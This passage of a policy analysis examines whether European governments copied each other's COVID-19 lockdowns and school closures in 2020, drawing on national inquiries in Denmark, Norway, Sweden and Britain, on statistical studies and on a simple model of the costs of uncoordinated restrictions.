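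The model describes politicians competing for the same voters, so it explains agreement within a country better than copying between countries. It also predicts that politicians diverge once experts can tell which policy is better. This fits Plümper and Neumayer's finding that party politics played a greater role in Europe after the first wave, although the difference between the waves was less clear than they suggested.

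The uncertainty was probably not complete, since governments had China's results and, from 16 March, the Imperial College simulation. They knew much less about how long closures would have to last or what they would cost. A government that can't estimate the odds can't do Southland's calculation. Following others then becomes an understandable rule of thumb, but that doesn't make copying more likely to be right.

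### When a neighbour's closure is good evidence

Copying can also be the best response to a threat that isn't yet visible at home. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the virus is already spreading undetected in its region. A neighbour with better testing would close its schools with a probability of 80% if the virus were spreading and 20% if it were not. When the neighbour closes, the probability of an undetected outbreak rises to

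(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

If missing an outbreak would do three times as much harm as closing needlessly, a government should close whenever the probability of an outbreak is above 25%. If a neighbour's closure raises the estimated probability past that threshold, a government that was right to stay open should now close, even though its own case count hasn't changed and nobody knows yet how well closures work.

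If another neighbour then closes because of its own, equally reliable test results, the probability rises to 80%. If that neighbour only copied the one before, the probability should stay at 50%. Governments may be unable to tell the difference, and so risk counting copies as independent evidence. Simmons and colleagues point out that even governments that update their beliefs rationally can take the wrong lesson from others' experience.

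A government that uses other countries' closures as evidence should respond most to countries that share many travellers with it and test widely. A leader who wants political cover should respond to the countries that voters and journalists use for comparison, even if few people travel between them. Bickley and colleagues found that travel restrictions spread along tourist routes, which fits the first motive, though governments have other reasons to match border restrictions. Studies that only count neighbours can't separate the two motives, because neighbouring countries usually share travellers and are also an obvious comparison.

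The closures in the thirteen countries that acted before their first case would be a better test of why governments copied each other. Those closures revealed little about where the virus was, but they gave other leaders as much protection from blame as any other closure. If neighbours responded to them as strongly as to closures in countries with known outbreaks, avoiding blame would be the more likely motive, provided the thirteen governments knew no more about the virus's spread than their case counts suggest.

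A neighbour's closure should be less useful as a warning to a government with good data of its own, but its leader is just as exposed to blame. Curini and colleagues found that countries with weaker institutions followed others more closely, which fits the use of closures as evidence. The stronger response among more democratic OECD countries points towards avoiding blame as the motive. Both findings have other possible explanations, and both motives may have been at work.

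Elections allow a cleaner comparison where the law fixes their dates, because those dates don't depend on whether the virus has arrived. If leaders copied to avoid blame, those about to face voters should have followed their neighbours more closely than those who had just won a term. Cabinet minutes and scientific advice could reveal motives more directly, but a leader who copied to avoid blame would have had good reason to present the decision as a response to the evidence.

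## What do the records of individual governments show?

Leaders clearly followed events abroad in March 2020, but it is hard to find a government that closed its schools only because another had. The closest case is Norway, which locked down less than a day after Denmark. Norway's official inquiry lists the Danish example as one of several reasons, but officials were probably planning a broad package of measures before Denmark announced its own. Italy's outbreak frightened other governments and infected their citizens, and its lockdown showed them that a democracy could confine its population.

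### Italy and the example of Wuhan

Italy was the first Western country to lock down nationwide. When Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte announced the lockdown on 9 March, the country had recorded more than 9,000 cases and 400 deaths. His government had already sealed off several northern towns in late February and closed all schools in the first week of March. An epidemic of this size was enough to alarm the government without a foreign example.

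The form of Italy's response is harder to explain without a foreign example. According to Koronakommisjonen's *Myndighetenes håndtering av koronapandemien* (2021), the report of Norway's official inquiry, neither WHO nor any Western country had planned to suppress an epidemic in this way. China's lockdown of Wuhan was the obvious precedent, and the WHO-China joint mission had praised it in late February. Italy therefore probably took the idea from China, but this evidence is circumstantial. Italy also locked down the whole country at once, which China never did.

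Statistical studies treat a country's own epidemic and events abroad as separate influences, but in early March the two overlapped for governments north of Italy. On the morning of 10 March, Norway had 239 recorded cases, and 104 of those people had caught the virus in Italy. Italy was the largest known source of infection in Norway, so a Norwegian minister who worried about Italy's outbreak was also worrying about Norway's.

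### Denmark acts before its neighbours

Denmark locked down before any other Nordic country, so it had no close neighbour to copy. The Danish Parliament's *Managing the Covid-19-Crisis* (2021), which summarises an inquiry by five professors, describes how quickly the government changed course. Until late February the health authorities thought the virus was unlikely to spread to Denmark. On 27 February, the day of the first confirmed case, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen summoned the cabinet's security committee and took over the response. She asked people to avoid public gatherings on 6 March. On 11 March she announced that schools and day care would close and that public employees in non-critical jobs would go home. Two days later the government announced that it would close the borders.

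The Danish Health Authority, the agency responsible for health emergencies, warned against closing schools and day care on the day Frederiksen announced the closures, according to Christensen and Mortensen (2021), two political scientists who worked on the inquiry. The inquiry found that ministers asked for medical advice and considered it, but insisted that the decision was political. It also found that they prioritized fighting the virus under a strict precautionary principle.

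Events in Italy in late February and early March caused particular concern in Denmark. The Danish inquiry's full report, Folketinget's *Håndteringen af covid-19 i foråret 2020* (2021), covers the foreign ministry's daily briefings on other countries, and its chapter on the lockdown decision has a section on embassy reports from 10 March. A government can use such reports to judge the danger, see which measures others have chosen, or find arguments for what it already wants to do. The reports therefore show that Danish officials were watching other countries, but don't establish that Denmark copied them.

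WHO's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March can't have started Denmark's move toward lockdown. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen had already said on 10 March that she would ask parliament to suspend its normal procedure so that it could pass emergency laws within a day. Her lockdown announcement falls in the five days after the declaration, when closures were most common, but preparations had already begun. At most, the declaration made it easier to go through with the lockdown.

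Danish officials also considered Norway's approach, but the government never formally adopted it. On 4 April senior health officials discussed by email whether Denmark should move towards Norway's strategy of suppressing the virus rather than only slowing it. Koronakommisjonen reports that the Danish inquiry found no sign that the idea went any further. Denmark's independent economic council later argued that the country had followed a similar strategy in practice.

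The Danish Parliament's inquiry compared Denmark with Norway, Germany and Sweden. Denmark, Norway and Germany adopted very similar measures at very similar times, while Sweden chose a different strategy. The inquiry concluded that political choice mattered more than institutions. This may explain why Sweden differed, but not why the other three governments made the same choice at about the same time. They could have been copying each other or reacting to the same news from Italy.

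### Norway's decision, hour by hour

Norway's decision is unusually well documented because Koronakommisjonen collected emails and text messages and interviewed the main participants. Two agencies advised the government. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health had most of the infectious disease specialists, while the Directorate of Health coordinated the response and had the power to impose measures.

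| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March, 10:00 | Health Minister Bent Høie suggests to parliament that limits on social contact are probably still some weeks away |
| 10 March, afternoon | The institute reports infections it can't trace to travel, and growing evidence that people spread the virus before they have symptoms |
| 11 March, 18:00 | Høie holds a press conference, then meets Bjørn Guldvog, the head of the directorate, to offer his support for far-reaching measures |
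| 11 March, 20:30 | Frederiksen holds the press conference at which she announces the Danish closures |
| 11 March, before midnight | Guldvog's staff write a list of possible measures in one hour |
| 12 March, 07:55 | Lars Øy, the prime minister's chief of staff, calls for one large package in place of gradual steps |
| 12 March, morning | The institute gets 15 minutes to comment on the list |
| 12 March, 14:00 | Prime Minister Erna Solberg announces the lockdown, including the closure of all schools and kindergartens |

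The Danish announcement probably came too late to start this process. Guldvog says that he recommended a broader package at his meeting with Høie, which followed the 18:00 press conference. But his staff wrote their list in a hurry after Frederiksen had spoken. He had it by midnight, though he had told the ministries' top officials that afternoon that new measures would need preparation and comments from each sector.

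In those hours Guldvog had gained the minister's support, WHO had declared a pandemic and Denmark had announced its closures. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, was also recommending strict measures in a draft report. The draft can't explain the list, because the institute received it at 22:09 and forwarded it to the directorate only the next morning. The draft may still have helped persuade the government to use the list. At 09:00 Høie's top official told both agencies that ECDC was recommending far stricter measures than Norway had in place.

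Norway's own epidemic was also getting worse. Recorded cases rose from 239 on the morning of 10 March to 621 two days later, but Norway reported its first death only on the evening after Solberg's announcement. An analysis based on deaths would miss both this increase and the news that the virus was spreading within the country.

The clearest reference to Denmark came from the opposition. On the morning of 12 March, Labour leader Jonas Gahr Støre told Solberg in a radio debate that Denmark had stronger measures and a prime minister who presented them herself. He said it was better to do a little too much early than to fall behind. While they were on the air, Øy emailed Høie and Solberg that it was time to "press the big button". Øy complained that the opposition and local councils kept demanding one more step, and argued that the government could relax the rules later if it had gone too far.

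This fits the political explanation for why stronger democracies followed their neighbours more closely. It also shows how hard it is to separate foreign from domestic influence. Støre's party would have put pressure on Solberg anyway, but after the Danish closures it had a specific measure to demand. Christensen and Mortensen note that the Norwegian inquiry lists "inspiration from Denmark" among the factors behind the lockdown.

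The school closures are the best evidence that the example mattered. *Scientization Under Pressure* (Christensen and Lægreid 2022), a study of expert advice in Norway, reports that in early March the institute wanted to wait until May or June before imposing major restrictions. When it saw the list on 12 March, it recommended closing schools only for the oldest pupils, because it was unsure how much children spread the virus and expected serious social harm. The Danish Health Authority had warned against closures the day before, so neither government was simply following its main health experts.

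Denmark was one of several influences on Norway's decision to close schools. Norway's education agency recommended closing all schools and kindergartens, prominent doctors had publicly demanded school closures, and Bergen and Oslo announced closures before the government did. The ECDC's report mentioned school closures, though it stressed the uncertainty about children.

Norway did not copy the Danish package item by item. Its list included hairdressers and tattoo parlours, which Denmark had not included in its announcement the evening before. Høie's top official had suggested them that morning.

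### What Norway learned from Italy

The Norwegian record shows a case of learning from abroad that could not be detected from adoption dates. On the evening of 11 March, the embassy in Rome emailed the prime minister's office about Italy's experience with strict measures. Øy noted that Italians were reacting to the constant changes and new restrictions. The next morning he proposed replacing gradual steps with a single package.

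He gave domestic reasons for this in his email, so the connection is only likely. But it shows that a government can learn something useful from a lockdown that is a few days old, because public reactions are visible almost at once, even though it takes weeks to see whether a lockdown reduces infections.

The Local's *Was Norway ill prepared for the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021) reports that Solberg told the inquiry her government found a longer-term strategy only at the end of March. Until then, its aim was to gain control and bring infections down. Imposing measures without a longer-term strategy is consistent with imitation, but an emergency can also force a government to act before it has one.

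The records also contain some evidence of blame avoidance. Høie told the inquiry that it was better to be criticised for doing too much than too little. That is a reason to act early whatever other countries do, unlike the wish not to be wrong alone. Officials in the northern municipality of Nordreisa came closer to that wish. They decided to close down with no recorded cases because they expected ski tourists from central Europe. The municipal doctor later said he wanted to be able to tell every resident that he had done what he could. He had worried about standing alone, and was relieved when the national government made the same decision.

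Norway seems to have followed other countries on some later measures but not on others. Christensen and Lægreid think the government recommended face masks probably mainly because many other countries had, since the institute doubted the masks' benefits. But Norway was one of very few countries to ban people from staying at their holiday cabins, after rural mayors argued that visitors could overwhelm local health services.

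### Why Sweden kept its primary schools open

Sweden saw the same news as its neighbours and changed strategy at almost the same time. On 10 March its Public Health Agency raised its assessment of the risk of widespread infection to very high. On 13 March it stopped trying to find every case and focused on slowing the spread and protecting the old and frail. Denmark had made a similar change on 11 March.

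Figures from Koronakommisjonen for spring 2020 show that the measures that followed were very different. The averages for closures cover only the European countries that imposed them, and the average for tests covers the European Union.

| | Denmark | Norway | Sweden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of national primary school closures | 30 | 64 | 0 | 68 |
| Days with some public places closed nationally | 33 | 64 | 0 | 56 |
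| Daily tests per 100,000 people | 250 | 55 | 35 | 86 |

Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 27 March. It also closed upper secondary schools and restricted entry from some countries. Otherwise it relied mainly on information and advice. Of the 31 European countries compared, only Sweden and Iceland kept their primary schools open.

The main difference was who made the final decision. In Denmark and Norway, politicians overruled the health experts who opposed closing primary schools. Swedish agencies have considerable independence from ministers, and Christensen and Lægreid say that Sweden delegated responsibility to its experts. This independence made it easier for the government to leave the decision to its experts, but didn't require it to. The Danish inquiry's emphasis on political choice is reasonable.

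The inquiry's chairman, Jørgen Grønnegård Christensen, told the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter that competing values did not reach the decision makers. He also thought that Sweden lacked the useful tension between two expert bodies with different starting points. Holmström (2021), the article based on that interview, also reports that the inquiry found that the government and every party in parliament accepted the agency's strategy of voluntary action and personal responsibility.

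If every party accepted Sweden's strategy, no opposition leader had much reason to cite Denmark as Støre did in Norway. Governments may therefore feel less pressure from foreign examples when an expert agency sets policy and the parties agree to follow it. This would explain why the neighbours' decisions had so little effect on the Swedish government, but one country is not enough to establish it.

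Sweden's Corona Commission later judged that relying mainly on voluntary advice had been broadly right. But it thought that Sweden should have taken stricter measures earlier in the spring, and that the government had depended too much on the Public Health Agency's assessments. The case suggests that an agency able to resist pressure to copy other countries can also be slow to respond when their experience is a real warning.

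### Britain and what seemed possible

The British government saw other countries close down but acted later than it would have if it had simply followed its neighbours. It closed schools on 20 March and announced a lockdown on 23 March, two weeks after Italy. By then, the United Kingdom had recorded more than 300 deaths.

Until mid-March, the British government had tried to slow the virus rather than suppress it, as China had done and Italy was doing. Cowley (2020) writes in the New Statesman that many people believe the Imperial College simulation of 16 March panicked the government into changing course. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who led that work, was a member of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group. If the simulation was decisive, the government was responding to a forecast about its own epidemic rather than to the number of countries that had locked down.

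The UK's official inquiry emphasizes the time lost before the first lockdown. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), the notice on its report about core decision-making, describes the response of the country's four governments as often "too little, too late". It concludes that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 saved lives but became inevitable only because of what those governments had done and failed to do. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* adds that all four failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, and that misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared made this worse. The inquiry found that a compulsory lockdown was already unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one.

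On this account, the UK government acted late because it underestimated the danger at home, and by then it had little choice but to lock down. The alarm that led Denmark and Norway to act in the second week of March had less effect in London. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on London's lead, so the four governments' decisions were not independent.

Other countries' lockdowns affected what British scientists thought a government could do. Neil Ferguson discussed this in a December 2020 interview with The Times (Whipple, 2020, *Professor Neil Ferguson*). In extracts published by UnHerd (2020), he says that people's sense of what was possible changed dramatically between January and March. He says SAGE's members had watched China's lockdown but thought only a one-party state could do it. They believed they "couldn't get away with it in Europe", Ferguson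 said, "and then Italy did it". A longer extract on The National Pulse, a partisan website, adds the words "And we realized we could."

UnHerd treats this as confirmation that Western countries imitated China, but Ferguson describes something closer to learning. According to the longer extract, he first suspected that China was hiding its true figures, but its data later convinced him that lockdowns worked. Italy's example convinced him that they were politically possible in a democracy.

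In a later interview, reported in Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson said that lockdowns could be effective "as we'd seen in Italy and China". In mid-March, only China's lockdown could have provided that evidence. Italy's national lockdown was a week old when the simulation appeared, and people infected before it began were still falling ill. Ferguson may have combined what he knew at the time with what he learned later.

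His statement is also about scientists. It doesn't show that Italy's example changed the minds of ministers, who made the final decision and, according to the inquiry, considered a compulsory lockdown too late. It is most useful for explaining how lockdowns became an option at all. Høie made a similar point about Norway to Koronakommisjonen. He thought that the idea of a society accepting such extensive measures for so long would have seemed rather theoretical to people before the pandemic.

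### How far to trust accounts given afterwards

Witnesses' memories can be unreliable even after a few months. In autumn 2020 the Danish inquiry interviewed the parliamentary parties' health spokespersons about meetings held since March. Christensen and Mortensen report that the spokespersons remembered the content and order of events very differently, and attribute this to how busy everyone had been. Norway's inquiry interviewed ministers and senior officials about ten months after the lockdown. The British hearings on core decision-making ran from October 2023 to May 2024, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Report published in Module 2 of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, so witnesses were recalling events more than three years old.

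Witnesses also testify knowing how things turned out. Camilla Stoltenberg, the head of Norway's public health institute, told Koronakommisjonen that the institute had changed its view of the situation between 10 and 12 March. The inquiry observed that the institute's report of 12 March did not reflect this change. She may have changed her mind before her staff could revise the text, but the written record doesn't confirm her account.

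Statements made at the time can mislead too. On the morning of 12 March, Solberg said on the radio that stronger advice would come step by step, although she already knew that the directorate was preparing a package and had agreed with Høie the night before not to reveal their plans. In Denmark, the inquiry found that information given to parliament and the public tended to suggest the measures strictly followed the health authorities' advice. Frederiksen denied giving the impression that the decision rested entirely on that advice, as The Local Denmark's *Danish prime minister rejects criticism over first lockdown announcement* (2021) reports.

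Emails and minutes avoid some of these problems, but they leave out private conversations and thoughts that nobody wrote down. The Danish inquiry could not interview ministers or civil servants about their decisions. *På myndighedernes anbefaling* (Henrichsen 2021) criticises the inquiry for relying on documents that the administration itself supplied and for hearing hardly any witnesses. Ministers may have been thinking about a neighbouring country even if such documents don't mention it, since they could see its prime minister on television.

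### Copying, alarm and political possibility

Norway is the strongest case for copying, but probably only for part of its decision. Cases were rising so quickly, and ECDC was calling for strict measures, so Norway would very likely have imposed many of them within days even if Denmark had waited. Denmark's example could more plausibly have affected the exact day Norway acted and its decision to close primary schools against the institute's advice. This effect is smaller than one might infer from the nearly simultaneous announcements, though a few days matter when infections are growing fast.

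Denmark and Italy are better examples of governments acting out of alarm. Italy faced a severe epidemic at home, and Denmark reacted to Italy's epidemic before any of its Nordic neighbours had closed their schools. Sweden was alarmed at the same time but chose different measures, so shared news can explain the timing of the Nordic countries' policy changes better than their choice of measures.

The strongest evidence that a government learned from abroad that a lockdown was politically possible comes from Britain, although the source is a scientific adviser and not the ministers who decided. Such learning would have added a lockdown to the measures a government was considering without forcing it to act. The government could then have adopted one weeks later in response to its own epidemic. Such a delayed influence could easily go undetected in a statistical model.

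## Did following others lead to better or worse timing than a joint plan would have?

Following others probably led many governments to lock down sooner than they would have based on their own case counts, and locking down sooner seems to have helped in most of Europe. A joint plan might have worked even better, mainly by coordinating when countries reopened. But governments had no joint plan for lockdowns in early 2020, so researchers can only compare countries that locked down earlier with those that did so later, or model what coordination would have achieved.

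### Too early or too late?

Sebhatu and colleagues raised the possibility that some countries closed sooner than they needed to. Curini goes further in his ECAEF essay, arguing that copying kept strict rules in force after conditions at home no longer justified them, that young people bore much of the cost, and that governments could repeat the mistake in future crises, "pandemic or otherwise". The opposite complaint is that governments waited too long. In *Lockdown policies and the dynamics of the first wave*, Plümper and Neumayer (2020) observe that many European governments would not take unpopular measures until the virus had become a major problem at home.

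These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the same date can be late in one country's epidemic and early in another's. In mid-March the virus was spreading fast in Spain, while Bulgaria had few known cases. Where the virus arrived late, a government that copied its neighbours' school closures was acting early in its own epidemic. Whether that was too early depends on how much harm the closure prevented and whether the government could reopen sooner.

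Curini's evidence can't settle this question. To show that the restrictions were excessive, he would need to estimate how strict each country should have been, and his essay doesn't do that.

### Closing early in the epidemic

Plümper and Neumayer studied European countries through the first wave. They count any national recommendation or order to stay at home as a lockdown. They classify a lockdown as early if the country had recorded fewer than 5 infections per 100,000 people by the day it began, medium late if it had recorded 5 to 10, and late if it had recorded more than 10.

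They found that countries the virus reached later had an advantage. For each extra day a country took to reach ten recorded cases, it took 1.44 days longer on average to get from ten to 1,000. They suggest that people in these countries had seen footage from Italian hospitals and were already keeping their distance, and that testing had improved by then.

Some governments wasted this advantage. Italy had recorded about 12 infections per 100,000 people when it locked down Lombardy and other northern areas on 8 March. Spain waited until it had 21, Belgium 26 and Ireland 47, although all three had seen what happened in Italy.

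The table shows the highest number of new infections per 100,000 people that countries recorded over two weeks. The medians are calculated from Plümper and Neumayer's figures for each country.

| Lockdown | Countries | Median peak |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 13 | 26 |
| Medium late | 6 | 94 |
| Late | 12 | 117 |
| None | 4 | 145 |

Speed seems to have mattered more than strictness. Countries that only recommended staying at home, but did so early, had low peaks too. Norway counts as having had no lockdown because it never ordered people to stay at home, but it closed schools and bars, and its peak was only 67. Plümper and Neumayer conclude that governments could to some extent choose between early, moderate measures and late, strict ones.

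The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of acting early, because both the timing and the peak are measured by recorded infections. A country that tested few people would have a low count on the day it locked down and a low peak afterwards, so it would look both early and successful. Many of the early countries are also in Central and Eastern Europe, where the virus arrived late and people had more time to change their behaviour. Testing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. Austria had done only 50% more tests per person than neighbouring Czechia, which locked down at an earlier stage, but Austria's peak was three times as high.

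The classification also favours early action. It counts Germany, the Netherlands and Russia as late because they tightened their rules when they had many more cases, although they began early. Counting them as early raises the median for early countries only from 26 to 29, so this isn't a serious problem for the comparison of peaks. It matters more for Plümper and Neumayer's observation that every country with an early, soft lockdown brought infections down to a very low level, because countries where a soft lockdown proved too weak were no longer in that group. Romania and Ukraine, which also began softly and then tightened, did not reach that level before the second wave.

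Deaths are a better measure than infections because countries missed fewer of them. Jinjarak, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Global COVID-19 Diffusion Patterns, January-April 2020*, compared OECD countries and emerging economies. For every additional point on the stringency index before a country's first death, its peak death rate was about 12% lower. They present this as an association, not proof that the restrictions caused the difference.

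The association is too strong for restrictions alone to explain it. A difference of only ten points on a scale of 100 would go with a peak about 70% lower. Governments that acted before their first death often had the most warning, and their citizens had the same warning. About a third of the 59 countries also hadn't clearly passed their first peak when the data ended in late April, so their true peaks may have been higher.

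Jinjarak and colleagues also followed each country from week to week. When stringency was ten points higher, the weekly growth in deaths was 22 percentage points lower two weeks later, 17 after three weeks and 13 after four. People who die of COVID-19 usually do so about three weeks after infection, so one would expect the largest effect to come later than two weeks. Some of the early slowdown may have come from people who began staying at home before the rules changed.

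### A week earlier in England and a lockdown in Sweden

The UK's official inquiry cites modelling in which starting the lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. Plümper and Neumayer mention simulations for Ireland in which acting a week earlier would have reduced the peak in known infections by about 75%.

Such large effects are possible. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay quadruples them, and avoiding it cuts them by 75%. The English estimate corresponds to about one doubling in the week. This slower growth is plausible because the government had been advising people to avoid unnecessary contact since 16 March, and many did.

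The English figure holds only if people would have obeyed an order on 16 March as well as they did a week later, when the danger was more obvious. It also leaves out deaths after 1 July, and an earlier lockdown would only have delayed some deaths past that date. Even a delay would have had some value, since treatment improved over the summer and vaccination began in December. The figure is better read as a sign that a week mattered a great deal than as a count of lives the government could certainly have saved.

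Imitating Denmark and Norway would have helped Britain. If the British government had locked down within three days of them, it would have acted even earlier than in the inquiry's hypothetical case.

*The lockdown effect* (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2021) estimates how a lockdown would have affected Sweden. It compares Sweden with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other European countries whose infections had followed a similar path to Sweden's before they locked down. The difference between the two in the following months is the estimated effect of not locking down. By this estimate, a nine-week lockdown would have reduced infections in the first half of 2020 by about 75% and deaths by about 38%, with little additional loss of economic output. The effect on infections and deaths would have taken three to four weeks to appear.

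The estimate for deaths is more believable than the one for infections. Sweden greatly expanded testing in June, and its recorded infections peaked in early July, long after deaths had, so many of the additional infections may reflect increased testing. Both estimates also depend on matching countries by their recorded infections in early March, when most infections went undetected. If Sweden already had a larger hidden outbreak than the countries it was matched with, it would have had more deaths even if it had locked down as they did.

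Sweden's peak in recorded infections was more than twice Norway's, and neither country had a stay-at-home order. This comparison points in the same direction as the estimate for deaths, but it also shows that Sweden had options other than such an order.

### The cost of long school closures

The best argument that governments overreacted is how long schools stayed closed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, 2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries. On average, pupils lost about 35% of a school year's normal learning, and children from poorer families lost more. Closures did not cause all of this loss, since illness and stress at home also made learning harder.

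Students can lose months of lessons when schools reopen late, compared with one week when schools close a week too early. Closing early didn't have to mean closing for long. Denmark was among the first countries to close its primary schools, yet it kept them closed for less than half as long as the European average. Governments followed their neighbours in imposing restrictions but apparently not in lifting them, so copying could have helped a country at the start of the epidemic and done nothing to limit the damage later.

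### What a joint plan could add

Under a joint plan, governments agree on what to do and when, but they need not all act on the same day. Using the same criteria, Italy might have closed its schools in February and a country with no known outbreak might have waited until April. A government that imitates another usually copies the date too, whether or not that date suits its own epidemic.

Governments that coordinate can also share their evidence and their doubts, so they are less likely to fall into an informational cascade.

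A joint plan, however, would have exposed every country to the same mistakes. If governments had agreed to follow their existing pandemic plans, which did not include lockdowns, most would probably have closed later than they did. They would also have had no country that took a different course, as Sweden did, to compare themselves with. The fairest comparison is therefore with a plan drawn up quickly in February, though it is doubtful that governments would have agreed on one in time.

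### How one state's order affected another's residents

The strongest evidence that governments' decisions affected people elsewhere comes from the United States. *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (Holtz, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) combined location data from millions of phones with the dates of stay-at-home orders in 2,502 counties from 1 March to 18 April 2020. It measured connections between places by counting visits and Facebook friendships between them.

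If 36% of the states connected to a given state adopted stay-at-home orders, people in that state reduced their movements as much as they did under their own state's order. The 36% is a weighted share, in which closely connected states count for more. If all the connected states had orders, the number of places people visited fell by 13%.

Part of the apparent effect of a local order was due to orders elsewhere. In a simple comparison, a county's order appears to reduce the number of places its residents visited by 6%. Once the model includes nearby counties, the reduction from the county's own order is 4%, and orders in half of the nearby counties reduce visits by another 2.3%. An order could also lead some people to cross the county border. When only one of two counties had an order, travel from it to the open county rose by about half a percent, but when both had one, travel between them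 fell by about the same amount.

Holtz and colleagues used fixed effects for each day to remove the influence of national news, but they did not account for local deaths or hospital admissions. New York's order came during New York's outbreak, so someone in Florida with friends in New York may have stayed home because those friends were ill, not because of the order.

The researchers used changes unrelated to the virus, such as rain, to test whether people responded to their friends' behaviour. When people in connected counties visited 3% fewer places, residents visited 5.6% fewer. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which is hard to accept as a general rule. If everyone cut back more than others had, each round of responses would be larger than the last, and movement would soon stop altogether.

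### A model of uncoordinated restrictions

Holtz and colleagues built a model to show what is lost when each state decides alone. Each state wants to reduce movement by a certain amount, but restrictions are costly. In slightly simplified notation, for a state that chooses restrictions p while the other chooses q,

reduction = p + z × q

total cost = (target − reduction)² + c × p

where z is the share of one state's restrictions that carries over to the other and c is the cost of each unit of restriction.

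Suppose that Northland and Midland both want a reduction of 10, c is 6, and z is 0.5, slightly above the median of 0.42 that Holtz and colleagues estimate for a state and its most influential partner. If each state decides alone, it tightens its rules until another unit would cost more than it gains, which happens when it is 3 short of its target. A joint planner would also count the benefit to the other state and stop at 2 short.

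| | Restrictions in each state | Reduction in movement | Total cost per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers | 7.00 | 7 | 51 |
| Spillovers, each decides alone | 4.67 | 7 | 37 |
| Spillovers, joint plan | 5.33 | 8 | 36 |

The two states gain far more from the spillovers than from the joint plan. Without a plan, they rely too much on each other, but in this example that leaves them only about 3% worse off.

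The problem gets worse when states aim for different reductions. If Midland wants a reduction of only 7, it imposes restrictions of 0.67 and gets most of its reduction from Northland. To compensate, Northland has to raise its restrictions from 4.67 to 6.67.

Holtz and colleagues report that states can be up to 69% worse off without coordination. Their formula squares the spillover between two states to get the loss, and the 69% appears to come from the pair with the largest spillover, 0.83. The median spillover gives a loss of 18%. The formula also applies only when restrictions are extremely costly. At such costs, states in the model would choose negative restrictions, which means encouraging people to move around more than usual. If restrictions can't fall below zero, no state would impose any, with or without a plan, and the loss would disappear. We can therefore learn little from the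 69% figure about the lockdowns of 2020.

The model also predicts the opposite of imitation. When Midland tightens its rules by one unit, Northland relaxes its own by half a unit, because Midland's tighter rules already reduce some of the spread. The model leaves out the possibility that a neighbour's closure shows how serious the danger is, or makes a closure easier to defend at home.

Suppose that each government in the example can point to the other's restrictions, and that this lowers the political cost of a unit from 6 to 4, while the cost to society remains 6. Each government then chooses restrictions of 5.33, as under the joint plan. If the political cost falls to 2, each chooses 6, and the total cost to society is 37, the same as when they neither copied nor coordinated. Imitation can therefore correct governments' tendency to leave the work to others, but nothing ensures that the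 correction is the right size.

### Reopening together

Coordination would probably have helped more when governments lifted restrictions than when they imposed them. In *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe*, Ruktanonchai, Floyd and colleagues (2020) used data on travel and infections to simulate different ways of reopening. If well-connected countries with strict measures lifted them too soon, a new epidemic across the continent could begin up to five weeks earlier. If countries instead used repeated short lockdowns, synchronizing them would halve the number needed to end community transmission in Europe.

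Synchronizing lockdowns helps because a country that has nearly eliminated the virus can import it again from one that is open. If both lock down at the same time, neither has many infections to export. The simulation shows what coordination could achieve under favourable conditions. In practice, people might not have obeyed repeated lockdowns equally well everywhere, and travellers from outside Europe would have kept bringing in the virus.

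These results suggest that imitation was a better substitute for a joint plan in March than it was later. By copying each other, governments locked down at nearly the same time without an agreement, but copying did not help them coordinate lifting the lockdowns.

### What governments have agreed since

WHO's members have since amended the International Health Regulations, the binding agreement under which WHO declared an emergency in January 2020. They have also adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. Neither agreement commits governments to close or reopen on a common schedule.

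Members adopted the changes to the regulations in 2024, and WHO introduced the new rules in September 2025 (Quick News Africa, *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness*, 2025). The rules add a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the existing one. A future declaration will have a legal basis, which WHO's use of the word "pandemic" in March 2020 did not, but WHO's advice on how to respond will still not be binding.

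The United States rejected the changes in July 2025, arguing that they could interfere with its right to set its own health policy. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that WHO cannot decide on lockdowns or similar measures, according to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025). The United States has since left WHO.

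WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without the United States. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan Canadian site, notes that Article 22 gives WHO no power to make countries impose lockdowns. As of November 2026, the agreement was not open for signature because WHO's members had not finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. They missed their original deadline of May 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators made progress in November and planned three more rounds for early 2027.

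Countries disagree about what they should get in return for sharing. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries could then hand over data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to about 20% of their production in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

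Sharing pathogens quickly could give governments better evidence at the start of an outbreak, so they would have less need to infer the danger from a neighbour's closure. But even if the annex is finished and enough countries ratify the agreement, each government will still decide for itself when to close and reopen its schools.

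## Have governments copied each other's responses to AI so far?

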